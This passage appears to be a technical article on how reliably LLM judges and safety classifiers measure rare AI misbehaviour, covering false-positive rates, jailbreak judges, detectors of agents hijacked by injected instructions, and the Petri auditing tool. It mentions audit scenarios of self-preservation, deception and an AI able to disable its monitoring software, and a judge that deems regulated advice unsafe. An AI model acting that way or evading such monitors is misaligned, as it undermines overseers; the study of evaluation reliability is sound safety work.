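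GPT-5.4 has perfect precision because it raised no false alarms. Even if all 1,000 pairs in the benchmark supplied a harmless plan, having no false alarms would be compatible with a false positive rate (FPR) of up to 0.3%. With an FPR of 0.3%, precision would be 95% at 8% prevalence but 19% at 0.1% prevalence.

One of the paper's other conclusions, that reasoning makes judges worse, also depends on prevalence. Qwen3-8B's F1 on balanced data fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when it reasoned before answering. At 8% prevalence, its F1 calculated from the figures in the table rises from 0.54 to 0.66 with reasoning, because reasoning removed most of its false alarms. The larger Qwen3 model does worse with reasoning at either prevalence.

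### Estimating how often it happens

An evaluator who reports the share of flagged items as the rate of a behaviour counts the false flags too. The earlier formula for that share can be rewritten to show them separately:

observed rate = recall × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Subtracting the true rate gives the bias, where FNR is the false negative rate:

bias = FPR − (FNR + FPR) × true rate

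For GPT-4.1 with the category named, false positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is 0.10/0.22, or 45%. At any lower rate, the judge overstates the rate of misbehaviour. It would report 10.1% for a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations and 10.8% for one that misbehaves in 1%, so a tenfold difference between the models would appear as a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

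Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula for a monitoring system at Pinterest. They point out that false alarms matter far more than misses when violations are rare. With a true rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, an FPR of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate, while missing 10% of violations lowers it by only a tenth.

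The standard correction is the same rearrangement that recovered a true rate of 10% from 17% of flags in the first section. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

If GPT-4.1 flags 14% of a model's answers, the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.88 − 0.10), or 5.1%. The correction requires an accurate FPR, and the rarer the behaviour, the more accurate it has to be. This is how the corrected rate changes if the evaluator's estimate of the FPR is one point too low or too high:

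| FPR used in the correction | Observed rate 14% | Observed rate 10.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 11% | 3.9% | −0.3% |

In the right-hand column, an error of one point either more than doubles the answer or makes it negative, which is impossible for a rate. The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either can be larger than the difference itself.

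Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance ≈ [var(observed) + true² × var(recall) + (1 − true)² × var(FPR)] / (recall − FPR)²

When the true rate is low, the recall term shrinks almost to zero while the FPR term keeps nearly its full weight. Human labels are therefore most useful on harmless items, since those are the items used to measure the FPR.

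Correcting for the judge's false positives may take so many labels that the judge is no longer worth using. With 1,000 hand-labelled harmless items, an estimated FPR of 10% has a 95% margin of about 1.9 points, which becomes 2.4 points after division by 0.78. If people instead labelled 1,000 random items and counted the harmful ones, they would measure a true rate of 1% to within about 0.6 points. The judge would be more useful for detecting change over time, because a constant FPR cancels out when last month's observed rate is subtracted from this month's.

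### Confidence intervals and shared calibration

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations typically report the judge's raw rate with no confidence interval. It proposes a corrected estimate whose interval accounts for both the limited number of test items and the limited number of human-labelled items used to measure the judge's errors. With 100,000 conversations and an observed rate of 10.8%, an interval based only on the test items would be about 0.2 percentage points either side, even though the error in the FPR could be ten times as large.

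*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against defaulting to a correction based on the judge's errors on one model's answers when comparing several target models. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of conversations, but the judge's FPR is 10% on the first model's answers and 12% on the second's, perhaps because the second writes more bluntly. The observed rates are 10.8% and 12.8%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 1.0% and 3.5%, so the second model appears to misbehave more than three times as often.

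The paper recommends reporting J, which is recall minus FPR, and how much it differs between models. A low J makes corrected estimates unstable, and a large difference suggests that the models need separate calibration sets. These checks are sensible but too weak for rare behaviours. In the example, J is 0.78 for one model and 0.76 for the other, which are both respectable and nearly equal. Comparing the two FPRs with the rate that the evaluator is trying to measure would give a better warning.

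### Harmless items are not all alike

All these calculations assume that the test set and the deployed system contain the same kinds of harmless items. In practice, the material differs.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much this matters for one kind of detector. These detectors check the record of an agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control through instructions hidden in a web page or email. In the 11 earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

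One of the detectors, a simple statistical classifier, flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless examples that are difficult to tell apart from attacks. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, the detector's precision falls from 11.7% when all the harmless sessions are ordinary to 7.6% with the benchmark's own mixture and 3.9% when they are all hard negatives.

They found the same problem with an LLM judge. AlignmentCheck is a prompt from Meta that asks a model whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two models on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo, and calculated its precision at a 2% attack rate:

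| Model | Benchmark | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5's recall is almost identical on the two benchmarks, but its false positive rate is eight times as high on AgentDrift. The 4% false positive rate is also rough, since it comes from about 15 false alarms in 392 harmless sessions, and the confidence interval for the 32% precision runs from 20% to 59%.

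A correction that uses the wrong false positive rate can be far off. Suppose an evaluator measures Sonnet's errors on AgentDojo and then applies the judge to traffic that resembles AgentDrift, where 2% of sessions are attacks. The judge flags 32% of sessions, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated attack rate of 34%.

A very low FPR can also be an artefact of the test. A classifier based on word frequencies raised no false alarms on AgentDrift, apparently because each type of session there has its own template. At the same threshold, it flagged nothing on AgentDojo, not even the attacks.

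The remedy is to measure the judge's errors on the traffic it will label. Dobi and colleagues do this by having people label a random subsample of that traffic. A more convenient sample could give the wrong error rates, for instance if the most widely viewed posts are also the hardest to judge. But when only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a random subsample contains about one harmful item per thousand, so it measures the FPR well and gives almost no information about recall.

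### Would a second judge help?

An obvious way to remove false alarms is to flag an item only when two judges agree. If each judge flagged 88% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, as GPT-4.1 did, and their errors were independent, both would flag 77% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones. Precision at 1% prevalence would rise from 8% to 44%. If the judges made exactly the same mistakes, precision would stay at 8%.

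In AlignmentCheck, the flags from Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with a kappa of 0.69. If the two models' errors were independent, their error rates would give a kappa of roughly 0.36 to 0.51, depending on which sessions are compared. The models evidently share some of their mistakes, though we can't tell from kappa whether these are mainly misses or false alarms.

Dobi and colleagues compared a majority vote of three models with a single human reviewer in two policy areas. In the first, the vote's FPR was 2.7 points below the reviewer's, as were those of the two most cautious models. The vote's recall was 5 points below the reviewer's, compared with 8 and 14 points for those two models. In the second area, the vote's FPR was higher than the most cautious model's. If the models' errors were independent, the vote's FPR would normally be well below that of any single model. Here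 voting caught some missed violations but did not reduce false alarms below the best model's level, which matters more when the behaviour is rare.

### Reading only the top of the list

Low precision is less of a problem when a person reads the flagged items. At 0.1% prevalence, someone reading random conversations finds one harmful case per thousand on average, while someone reading only those flagged by GPT-4.1 finds one per 115. At three minutes per transcript, the average time to find a case falls from 50 hours to about six, which helps an auditor who only needs to show that the behaviour exists.

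The false alarms may be worth reading too. Dobi and colleagues report that their policy experts usually find borderline material, and rarely anything plainly innocent, when they review an LLM's false positives. Abbasi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B flagged 21% of sessions in which an attacker had tried and failed, and a security team would probably want to see those.

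If the judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the reader can start with the highest. For a reader with time for 100 transcripts, only the precision among the top 100 matters, so not every tool should be judged by its overall precision. But a judge that ranks transcripts well overall may still give some of its highest scores to transcripts that don't contain the behaviour.

On AgentDrift, the LLM judge AlignmentCheck, with Llama 3.3 70B, ranked sessions slightly better overall than a simple classifier that used only features such as the number of actions, but it was worse at putting attacked sessions at the top of the list. AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.86 and the classifier 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. At a 2% attack rate, AlignmentCheck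 had an average precision of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the classifier and 0.02 for random ordering.

### Telling the judge how rare the behaviour is

Telling a judge the expected prevalence might make it more careful, just as a human expert who knows that a disease is rare will want stronger evidence before diagnosing it. Srivastav and colleagues, *PreAct-Bench*, and Abbasi and colleagues don't test this, because they change the prevalence only when calculating results, after the judges have given their verdicts. The closest evidence comes from Deshpande and colleagues, who used the word "outliers" in their prompt, which hints that the behaviour is rare, but did not isolate its effect.

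The judges that Weng and colleagues tested changed many verdicts when the policy required clear evidence for an "unsafe" verdict, so there is some reason to expect an effect. It is less certain that the effect would help. A judge that applied a stricter standard for every case would flag fewer true cases as well as fewer false ones, as o3 did, and might stop flagging entire categories.

A judge that took the number literally would have a further problem. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule says that

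odds after the evidence = strength of the evidence × odds before

At 0.1% prevalence, the prior odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 999. A judge asked whether an item is more likely harmful than harmless should label it harmful only if its text is more than 999 times as probable in a harmful item as in a harmless one. Even a perfectly rational judge would therefore label nearly all subtle cases harmless. It would be safer to have the judge score the evidence without regard to prevalence and let the operator set the threshold.

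A direct, inexpensive test would be to give a judge the same labelled items under four prompts, three stating a prevalence of 50%, 1% or 0.1% and one stating none, and compare recall and FPR. If FPR fell much faster than recall as the stated prevalence decreased, stating the prevalence would be worthwhile.

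## Comparisons with human labels on unfamiliar outputs

A judge's recall and false positive rate (FPR) come from comparing its verdicts with human labels. The developer collects a few hundred responses, has people label each one harmful or harmless, runs the judge on the same set and reports how often its verdicts match the labels. The developer then applies the judge to unlabelled material, assuming it will make the same errors there. Alloula and colleagues point out that developers rarely test judges beyond human agreement on simple, static benchmarks.

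The human-labelled sets are often small. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators labelled 90 responses between them, and the judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). A sample of that size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 92%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) relies on 2.46 million machine-labelled outputs, of which one person checked 105.

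Published error rates also need checking. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge agreed with human experts on 234 of 270 responses. The paper reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are the 10 false positives and 26 false negatives divided by all 270 responses, rather than by the number of harmless and harmful responses respectively. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 harmless, so the judge missed 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of responses were harmful, the published rates would give a precision of 20%, and the recalculated rates would give 6%.

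### Four judges on the same 596 responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on the responses that HarmBench's developers had used to validate their own classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. Gao's figures imply that 270 of the 596 responses, or 45%, were harmful. The last column below follows from precision and recall:

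| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

A researcher using these judges to measure how often a model misbehaves could therefore report a rate from 3% to 53% for the same text, depending on the judge. All four judges have a precision above 80%, so someone who validated them by reading only the flagged responses would approve all four.

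Gao calls this comparison "calibration", meaning agreement with the human majority. The word more often means that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, which he did not test.

One recommended correction is to multiply the flagged share by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, very close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B it gives 8%, which is too low because the correction removes false alarms but can't restore missed cases. The correction also works only if precision stays the same, and precision changes with prevalence.

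Gao's other recommendation, to use a dedicated classifier rather than a prompted chat model, has weaker support. He tested three small chat models without tuning their prompt, and the classifier had the advantage of its own validation set. Larger chat models might do much better.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

A target model's answers may differ from the labelled set only in style. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues took 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one three times, as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so any large change in a judge's error rates came from the style.

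The story version had the largest effect:

| Judge | FNR, original | FNR, story | FPR, original | FPR, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three judges became more lenient with both harmful and harmless stories, while Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. There were only 50 harmful responses, so the HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise in false negative rate (FNR) is 12 extra misses, and WildGuard's 10-point rise is five. The news tone doubled the HarmBench classifier's FNR to 24% but hardly affected the other judges. Bulleted lists improved every judge's accuracy by one or two responses in 100, which is too few to support a conclusion.

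These shifts matter most when ranking models, because a ranking depends on the judge having the same error rates for every model. If one target model tends to answer in narrative form, three of these four judges would make it look safer than a model that gives the same content in plain prose.

#### Apologies and longer answers

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose judges on a different task, in which the judge sees two responses to the same request and decides which is safer or declares a tie. The judges agreed with the human verdicts on 62% to 71% of the 2,303 test pairs, which covered five kinds of harm. The annotators had training and a detailed rubric that the judges never saw, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of safety.

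The first test repeated the identical task at temperature 0. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%, while most of the others changed fewer than 1%. The changes largely cancelled out, and no model's overall win rate moved by more than one percentage point.

They then added a sentence of apology to the start of a response and changed nothing else. A judge comparing the two versions should have called a tie, since the harmful content was the same, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the apologetic one. The paper's headline figure of 98% comes from this test, which exaggerates the effect because the apology is the only difference between the responses.

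In a second test, closer to normal use, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. It fell by 8 with Command R and barely changed with Command R Plus. Many people expect judges to favour long answers, but lengthening responses without adding information changed win rates by 2 points at most. The order of the two responses had a larger effect than the apology or the length, with shifts of up to 29 points.

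Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably less affected by the apology. Command R Plus was among the two judges with the lowest human agreement (62%) but was one of the least affected. Across all 11 judges, the correlation between human agreement and the size of the apology effect is only about 0.14. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the plausible explanation that if most of the safe responses in a labelled set begin with an apology, a judge that merely looks for apologies will agree with the labels, and the test can't distinguish it from a judge that recognises harm.

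A panel of three judges chosen for opposite biases was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it.

#### A tool for running such tests

RAND, a nonprofit research institution, has released software that automates these checks. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Judge Reliability Harness*. The software takes a labelled dataset and generates altered copies of each response. Some copies add blank lines, change the indentation, paraphrase the response, or make it longer or shorter, none of which should change the verdict. Others change the response so that the correct verdict reverses. A person can accept, edit or reject each altered copy. The software also repeats identical items to measure how much the judge's verdicts vary.

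The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On HarmBench, the average share of correct verdicts was 50% to 62% after layout changes and 72% after paraphrasing. The paper concludes that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrasing does, but the order was reversed on FORTRESS, a set of tests on national security and public safety, with 73% to 83% after layout changes and 58% after paraphrasing.

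Neither result is firm, because each test used only about 10 to 16 items per judge. If a judge gets six out of ten right, its true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 80%. The paper also describes judges as "robust" on HarmBench, where their average scores were between 60% and 74%. The software is more useful than these first results because a developer can run it on a larger set.

### Outputs from attempts to break a model

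Safety researchers often test a model by trying to make it comply with requests it should refuse. The responses can be garbled or evasive, or start to comply and then drift off the subject, unlike most examples in a validation set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected such responses from four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests and five ways of eliciting a response, including simply asking. People labelled 6,642 responses on a five-point scale, where the top three levels counted as harmful.

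They compared these labels with verdicts from four specialised judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, the judges' average accuracy was 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a caption. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 90% on its own validation set in Gao's study and 83% on the unaltered responses used by Eiras and colleagues. In this study, it was 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% on Gemma 3 27B's. About half the responses were harmful in each study, so prevalence doesn't explain the drop.

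#### How the sample was chosen

Much of the drop probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues selected responses. To save effort, people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, and the easy cases, such as outright refusals, were missing. The low accuracy on plain requests supports this explanation, because no attack had distorted those responses.

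Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, including all 220 that are harmful. A second judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would classify 9,220 of the 10,000 correctly, or 92%. On a sample of the flagged responses that was half harmful and half harmless, it would flag everything and score 50%. "Close to chance" therefore describes how well the judges separate harmful from harmless responses among those another judge has flagged. Their accuracy on all responses could be much higher.

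The flagged responses still matter, because researchers count them as successful attacks. Some methods produce thousands of responses to a single request and succeed if the judge flags any one of them. With an FPR of 0.1% and 1,000 harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 0.63

if the errors are independent. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision.

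#### Numbers that conflict

The paper describes the labelled responses as "harmful (1437, 78%) and harmless (5205, 22%)", but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper also says that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5. If so, levels 3 to 5 can hold at most three-fifths of the total, so 78% harmful is impossible and the counts are probably right. StrongREJECT would then have been wrong about nearly four in five of the responses it flagged. It is worth recounting the released data before relying on that figure.

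The introduction also gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels (2,370 and 4,272) add up to 6,642.

#### Shared mistakes and a contrasting result

When three judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was usually wrong too, with accuracies such as 17%, 23% and 30%, so unanimous judges were not reliably correct. Schwinn and colleagues released 971 responses that at most one judge got right, as a test for future judges. Some of these may be mislabelled. A manual review of 90 labels confirmed 95% of them. If 5% of the labels in the balanced subset are wrong, about 140 responses are mislabelled, and many of those would be among the 971.

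None of the four judges is a current general-purpose model, so the study doesn't show how newer judges would perform. Llama Guard 3, one of the four, also did well in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where it matched the consensus of two raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors were false alarms. But that average concealed a large error in a control test on RWKV, a model with an unusual architecture, where the judge's labels gave an attack success rate of 32.3%, far above the human rate.

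### Which harms and languages produce disagreement

An overall score can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a system of three automated evaluators with 600 human labels. The system agreed with the human labels on 89% of the responses but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. It missed 33% of the harmful responses in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so it would understate biological risk relative to cyber risk.

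The mix of categories affects overall agreement with human labels. Half of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, where judges agreed with people most. Llama 3 70B agreed with people on 71% of all pairs, but would score 65% if the five categories counted equally. No judge reached 60% agreement on self-harm.

#### Regulated advice and violence

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 356 English questions and answers and on translations into five other languages. Of the 356, 300 concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as whom to hire. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar overt harms. The study had no human labels, so it measures agreement between judges rather than accuracy.

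The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the English answers, with raw agreement in brackets. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and it works for more than two judges.

| Question to the judge | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
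| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed no more than chance would predict on whether advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o mini gave every answer the same verdict in every language, evidently "safe". It had also written the answers, which may have made it more lenient. The two judges applied different policies, and the question "Is the response safe?" doesn't determine which policy is right.

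Advice is also harder to judge because the fault is often something missing. A violent passage is there in the text, but a judge can detect a missing warning only if it recognizes that the answer needs one. When the target model predicted someone's credit score in one confident sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge the researchers examined by hand, often failed to detect that there was no disclaimer. In one case it rated an English answer safe but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because the translation lacked a warning.

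The comparison makes violence look easier to judge than it is, though, because the target model refused most of the violent requests and refusals are easy to recognise. A fair test would compare advice with violent content that the model actually produced, and too few of the 56 examples contain any.

Agreement varied less by language than by subject. For violence, alpha on safety was about 0.6 in English, French and Arabic, 0.56 in Farsi, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. For advice, it was just below zero in every language. The published French and Farsi results for advice are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error. The researchers used machine translation, so the lower alpha in Hindi and Telugu could come partly from the translations rather than from the judges.

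### When people disagree with each other

The studies that use human labels mostly treat one label per response as correct, but people could reasonably disagree. Some would see the kettle answer as a helpful tip, for example, and others as an advertisement.

Consider 1,000 responses. On 800, everyone agrees. On the other 200, 60% of informed people choose one verdict and 40% the other, and the majority verdict becomes the gold label. Judge A always sides with the majority, and judge B sides with the minority on all 200 contested responses:

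| | Accuracy against the gold label | Agreement with a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100% | 92% |
| Judge B | 80% | 88% |

The gold label overstates judge A's accuracy, since many people would dispute some of its verdicts. It also overstates judge B's errors, since two in five people agree with each of the verdicts that make up its 20% error rate. The judges differ by only 4 points in agreement with people, but by 20 points in accuracy against the gold label.

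In the same example, two randomly chosen people agree 90.4% of the time, less often than judge A agrees with a person. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a similar result, which is common in validation studies. On a sample of 80, agreement between judges and people matched or exceeded agreement among people, and the paper concludes that the judges are a reliable proxy for human judgement. However, a judge can reach that level by siding with the majority on contested cases, and people may still want those cases decided differently.

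How much people disagree varies by task. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which isn't about safety, five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the responses. The judge matched the winning label on 75.5% of responses where two of the five people had chosen it, and on 80% where three or four had. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of responses in a public dataset, and argues that human annotators would probably disagree more.

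In two other studies, disagreement among annotators can't explain the judge's errors. Nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave almost identical ratings (average correlation 0.97), so a large gap between their ratings and the judge's would be due to judge error. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two annotators agreed well on what counts as a refusal (kappa 0.76), but the judge labelled many refusals as compliance.

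Human labels can also contain the same mistakes as a judge's labels. Gao added harmless framing to 80 harmful responses and had two people label them. They disagreed on five, and in two of those a polite refusal at the start had misled one of the annotators, much as apologies misled the judges.

The remedy is to have several people label each response and to publish how many chose each label. An evaluator can then report the judge's errors on unanimous cases separately and treat disputed cases as policy questions that collecting more labels won't settle.

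### What an agreement figure supports

High agreement with human labels is good evidence that a judge will do well on other responses from similar target models, in similar styles and under the same definition of harm. For responses that differ in these ways, it is only a reason to try the judge. The HarmBench classifier reached 90% agreement on its own validation set, but its agreement was lower on stories and on responses that another judge had flagged.

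For a new target model, the evaluator needs new labels, including some for responses that the judge passed. Labelling only the flagged responses measures precision but not recall. Each category also needs its own sample. If a judge misses about 25% of harmful responses, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 72 harmful responses per category. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) had 200 labelled responses in total and states that most categories had too few for a reliable estimate.

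An evaluator who can't collect new labels can reuse existing ones by rewriting the labelled outputs in the new model's usual style, as Eiras and colleagues did. People then only need to check that the rewriting preserved the content. If the judge misses many more harmful outputs after the rewriting, the old agreement figure doesn't apply to the new model. A stable miss rate would be weaker evidence that the figure still applies, because the new model may also produce kinds of harm that the old set doesn't contain.

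## How the judges inside auditing tools were set up and checked

An evaluator needs new labels for each new target model. Labelling is harder for an auditing tool because the tool also invents the situations it puts the target model in, so nobody has labelled anything quite like its transcripts. The main auditing tool of this kind is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

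### From seed to reader

A Petri audit starts with a seed instruction, usually a short paragraph about a scenario to try, written by a person. One seed in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a hospital where an AI system reviews patient cases and could switch off the software that monitors it.

A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. The default limit is 30 turns, according to the tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

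The judge, another model, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as self-preservation and deceiving the user. In Anthropic's original design, the judge first extracts quotations and then bases its summary on them, which substantially reduced invented details. A researcher then sorts the transcripts by score and reads the most interesting ones.

The conversation is open-ended, but the seeds and dimensions are set in advance. People write the seeds because, in Anthropic's experience, current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios. The dimensions are a taxonomy like any other, with 36 entries in the first release and 38 now. Users can replace both, but someone still has to think of the problem or of a situation that would reveal it. If no seed leads to a question about household chores, the target model has no occasion to recommend the Brightwell sachets.

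The list does include some very broad dimensions. "Misaligned behavior" covers anything concerning, so a Petri judge answers a general question as well as the category-specific ones. Anthropic found this dimension among the hardest to calibrate. Judges sometimes gave a high score to something merely noteworthy, even when the rubric explicitly excluded it. Adding "distractor" dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" let judges record such things elsewhere, and scores on the broad dimension sometimes improved. Anthropic describes this evidence as anecdotal.

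### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 target models with 111 seeds. Five models served as both auditor and judge: OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. This produced 555 transcripts per target, each scored by all five judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for safest model.

Anthropic compared the judges with one another but did not report a comparison with human labels. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation was typically 0.75 to 0.85. The judge o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and scored worrying transcripts too low, possibly because Anthropic had tuned the judge prompt for Claude Opus 4.1.

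As a judge, GPT-5 gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini lower misalignment scores than the other judges did, but it did not do this for most other targets. This can distort a ranking more than o4-mini's general leniency does. Averaging over five judges reduces the bias but does not remove it. If GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models 0.1 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, their five-judge averages would fall by 0.02, which could decide a near tie.

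Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms and advises users to check the judge against a small set of transcripts they have read themselves.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181 and added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Three models judged each transcript, but *Petri 2.0* again reported no comparison with human labels. The third version lets users adapt the auditor and the target separately, and an add-on can run the target inside the software it is deployed with. Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer.

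### One dimension at a time

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared Petri's judge with a human reader in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They wanted to make audits more realistic, so that target models would be less likely to notice they were being tested. To measure progress, they needed a judge that could recognise when a target said it was in a test.

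Petri's default judge scores about forty dimensions in a single call. Ahlqvist and colleagues built a version that scores one dimension per call, with the same rubric text. One of them then rated 65 transcripts on the judge's 10-point scale:

| Judge | Dimensions per call | Rank correlation with human | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | One | 0.82 | 1.60 | −0.15 |
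| Claude Opus 5 | All | 0.76 | 1.97 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.70 | 1.52 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | All | 0.49 | 2.71 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | One | 0.25 | 2.80 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 0.16 | 3.08 | −2.80 |
| Opus 5 and Sol, averaged | One | 0.80 | 1.45 | −0.44 |

With the default prompt, Opus 5 scored transcripts one point too low on average. Scoring one dimension at a time removed most of that bias, perhaps because the judge no longer had to answer forty questions at once. Ahlqvist and colleagues adopted this format and averaged the scores from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that agreed best with the human ratings.

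Revising the prompt helped, but the choice of model mattered far more. With one dimension per call, replacing GPT-5.4 with Opus 5 raised the correlation by 0.57, while the new format raised it by 0.05 for Opus 5 and 0.09 for GPT-5.4. With 65 transcripts, gains that small could be chance. The drop in bias is stronger evidence for the new format.

The result also seems to conflict with Anthropic's experience that extra dimensions can help. The difference may depend on what the judge has to detect. A judge checking for test awareness mostly needs to find a passage where the target mentions a test. "Misaligned behavior" has no such clear sign, so a judge may need other dimensions to separate it from behavior that is merely odd. Nobody has tested this explanation against human labels.

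Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the default format for the "concerning" score, which summarises a target's misbehaviour, because the judge bases that score on the other dimensions. They acknowledge that they did not validate this score, which is the one closest to what an auditor wants to know.

Averaging two judges' scores can also hide a disagreement about what counts as a fault, because the average matches neither judge's view. One dimension, for example, covers targets that follow the user against the operator's instructions. In the more realistic audits of Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 never scored this above 4, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 transcripts a 5 or more. Opus 5 typically rated the target's behaviour in those transcripts admirable.

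#### Weaknesses of the human check

The human who rated the transcripts usually did not know which model was the target or which judge had given which score. But the rater read the judges' scores and justifications while rating, which may have biased the human ratings towards the judges' scores.

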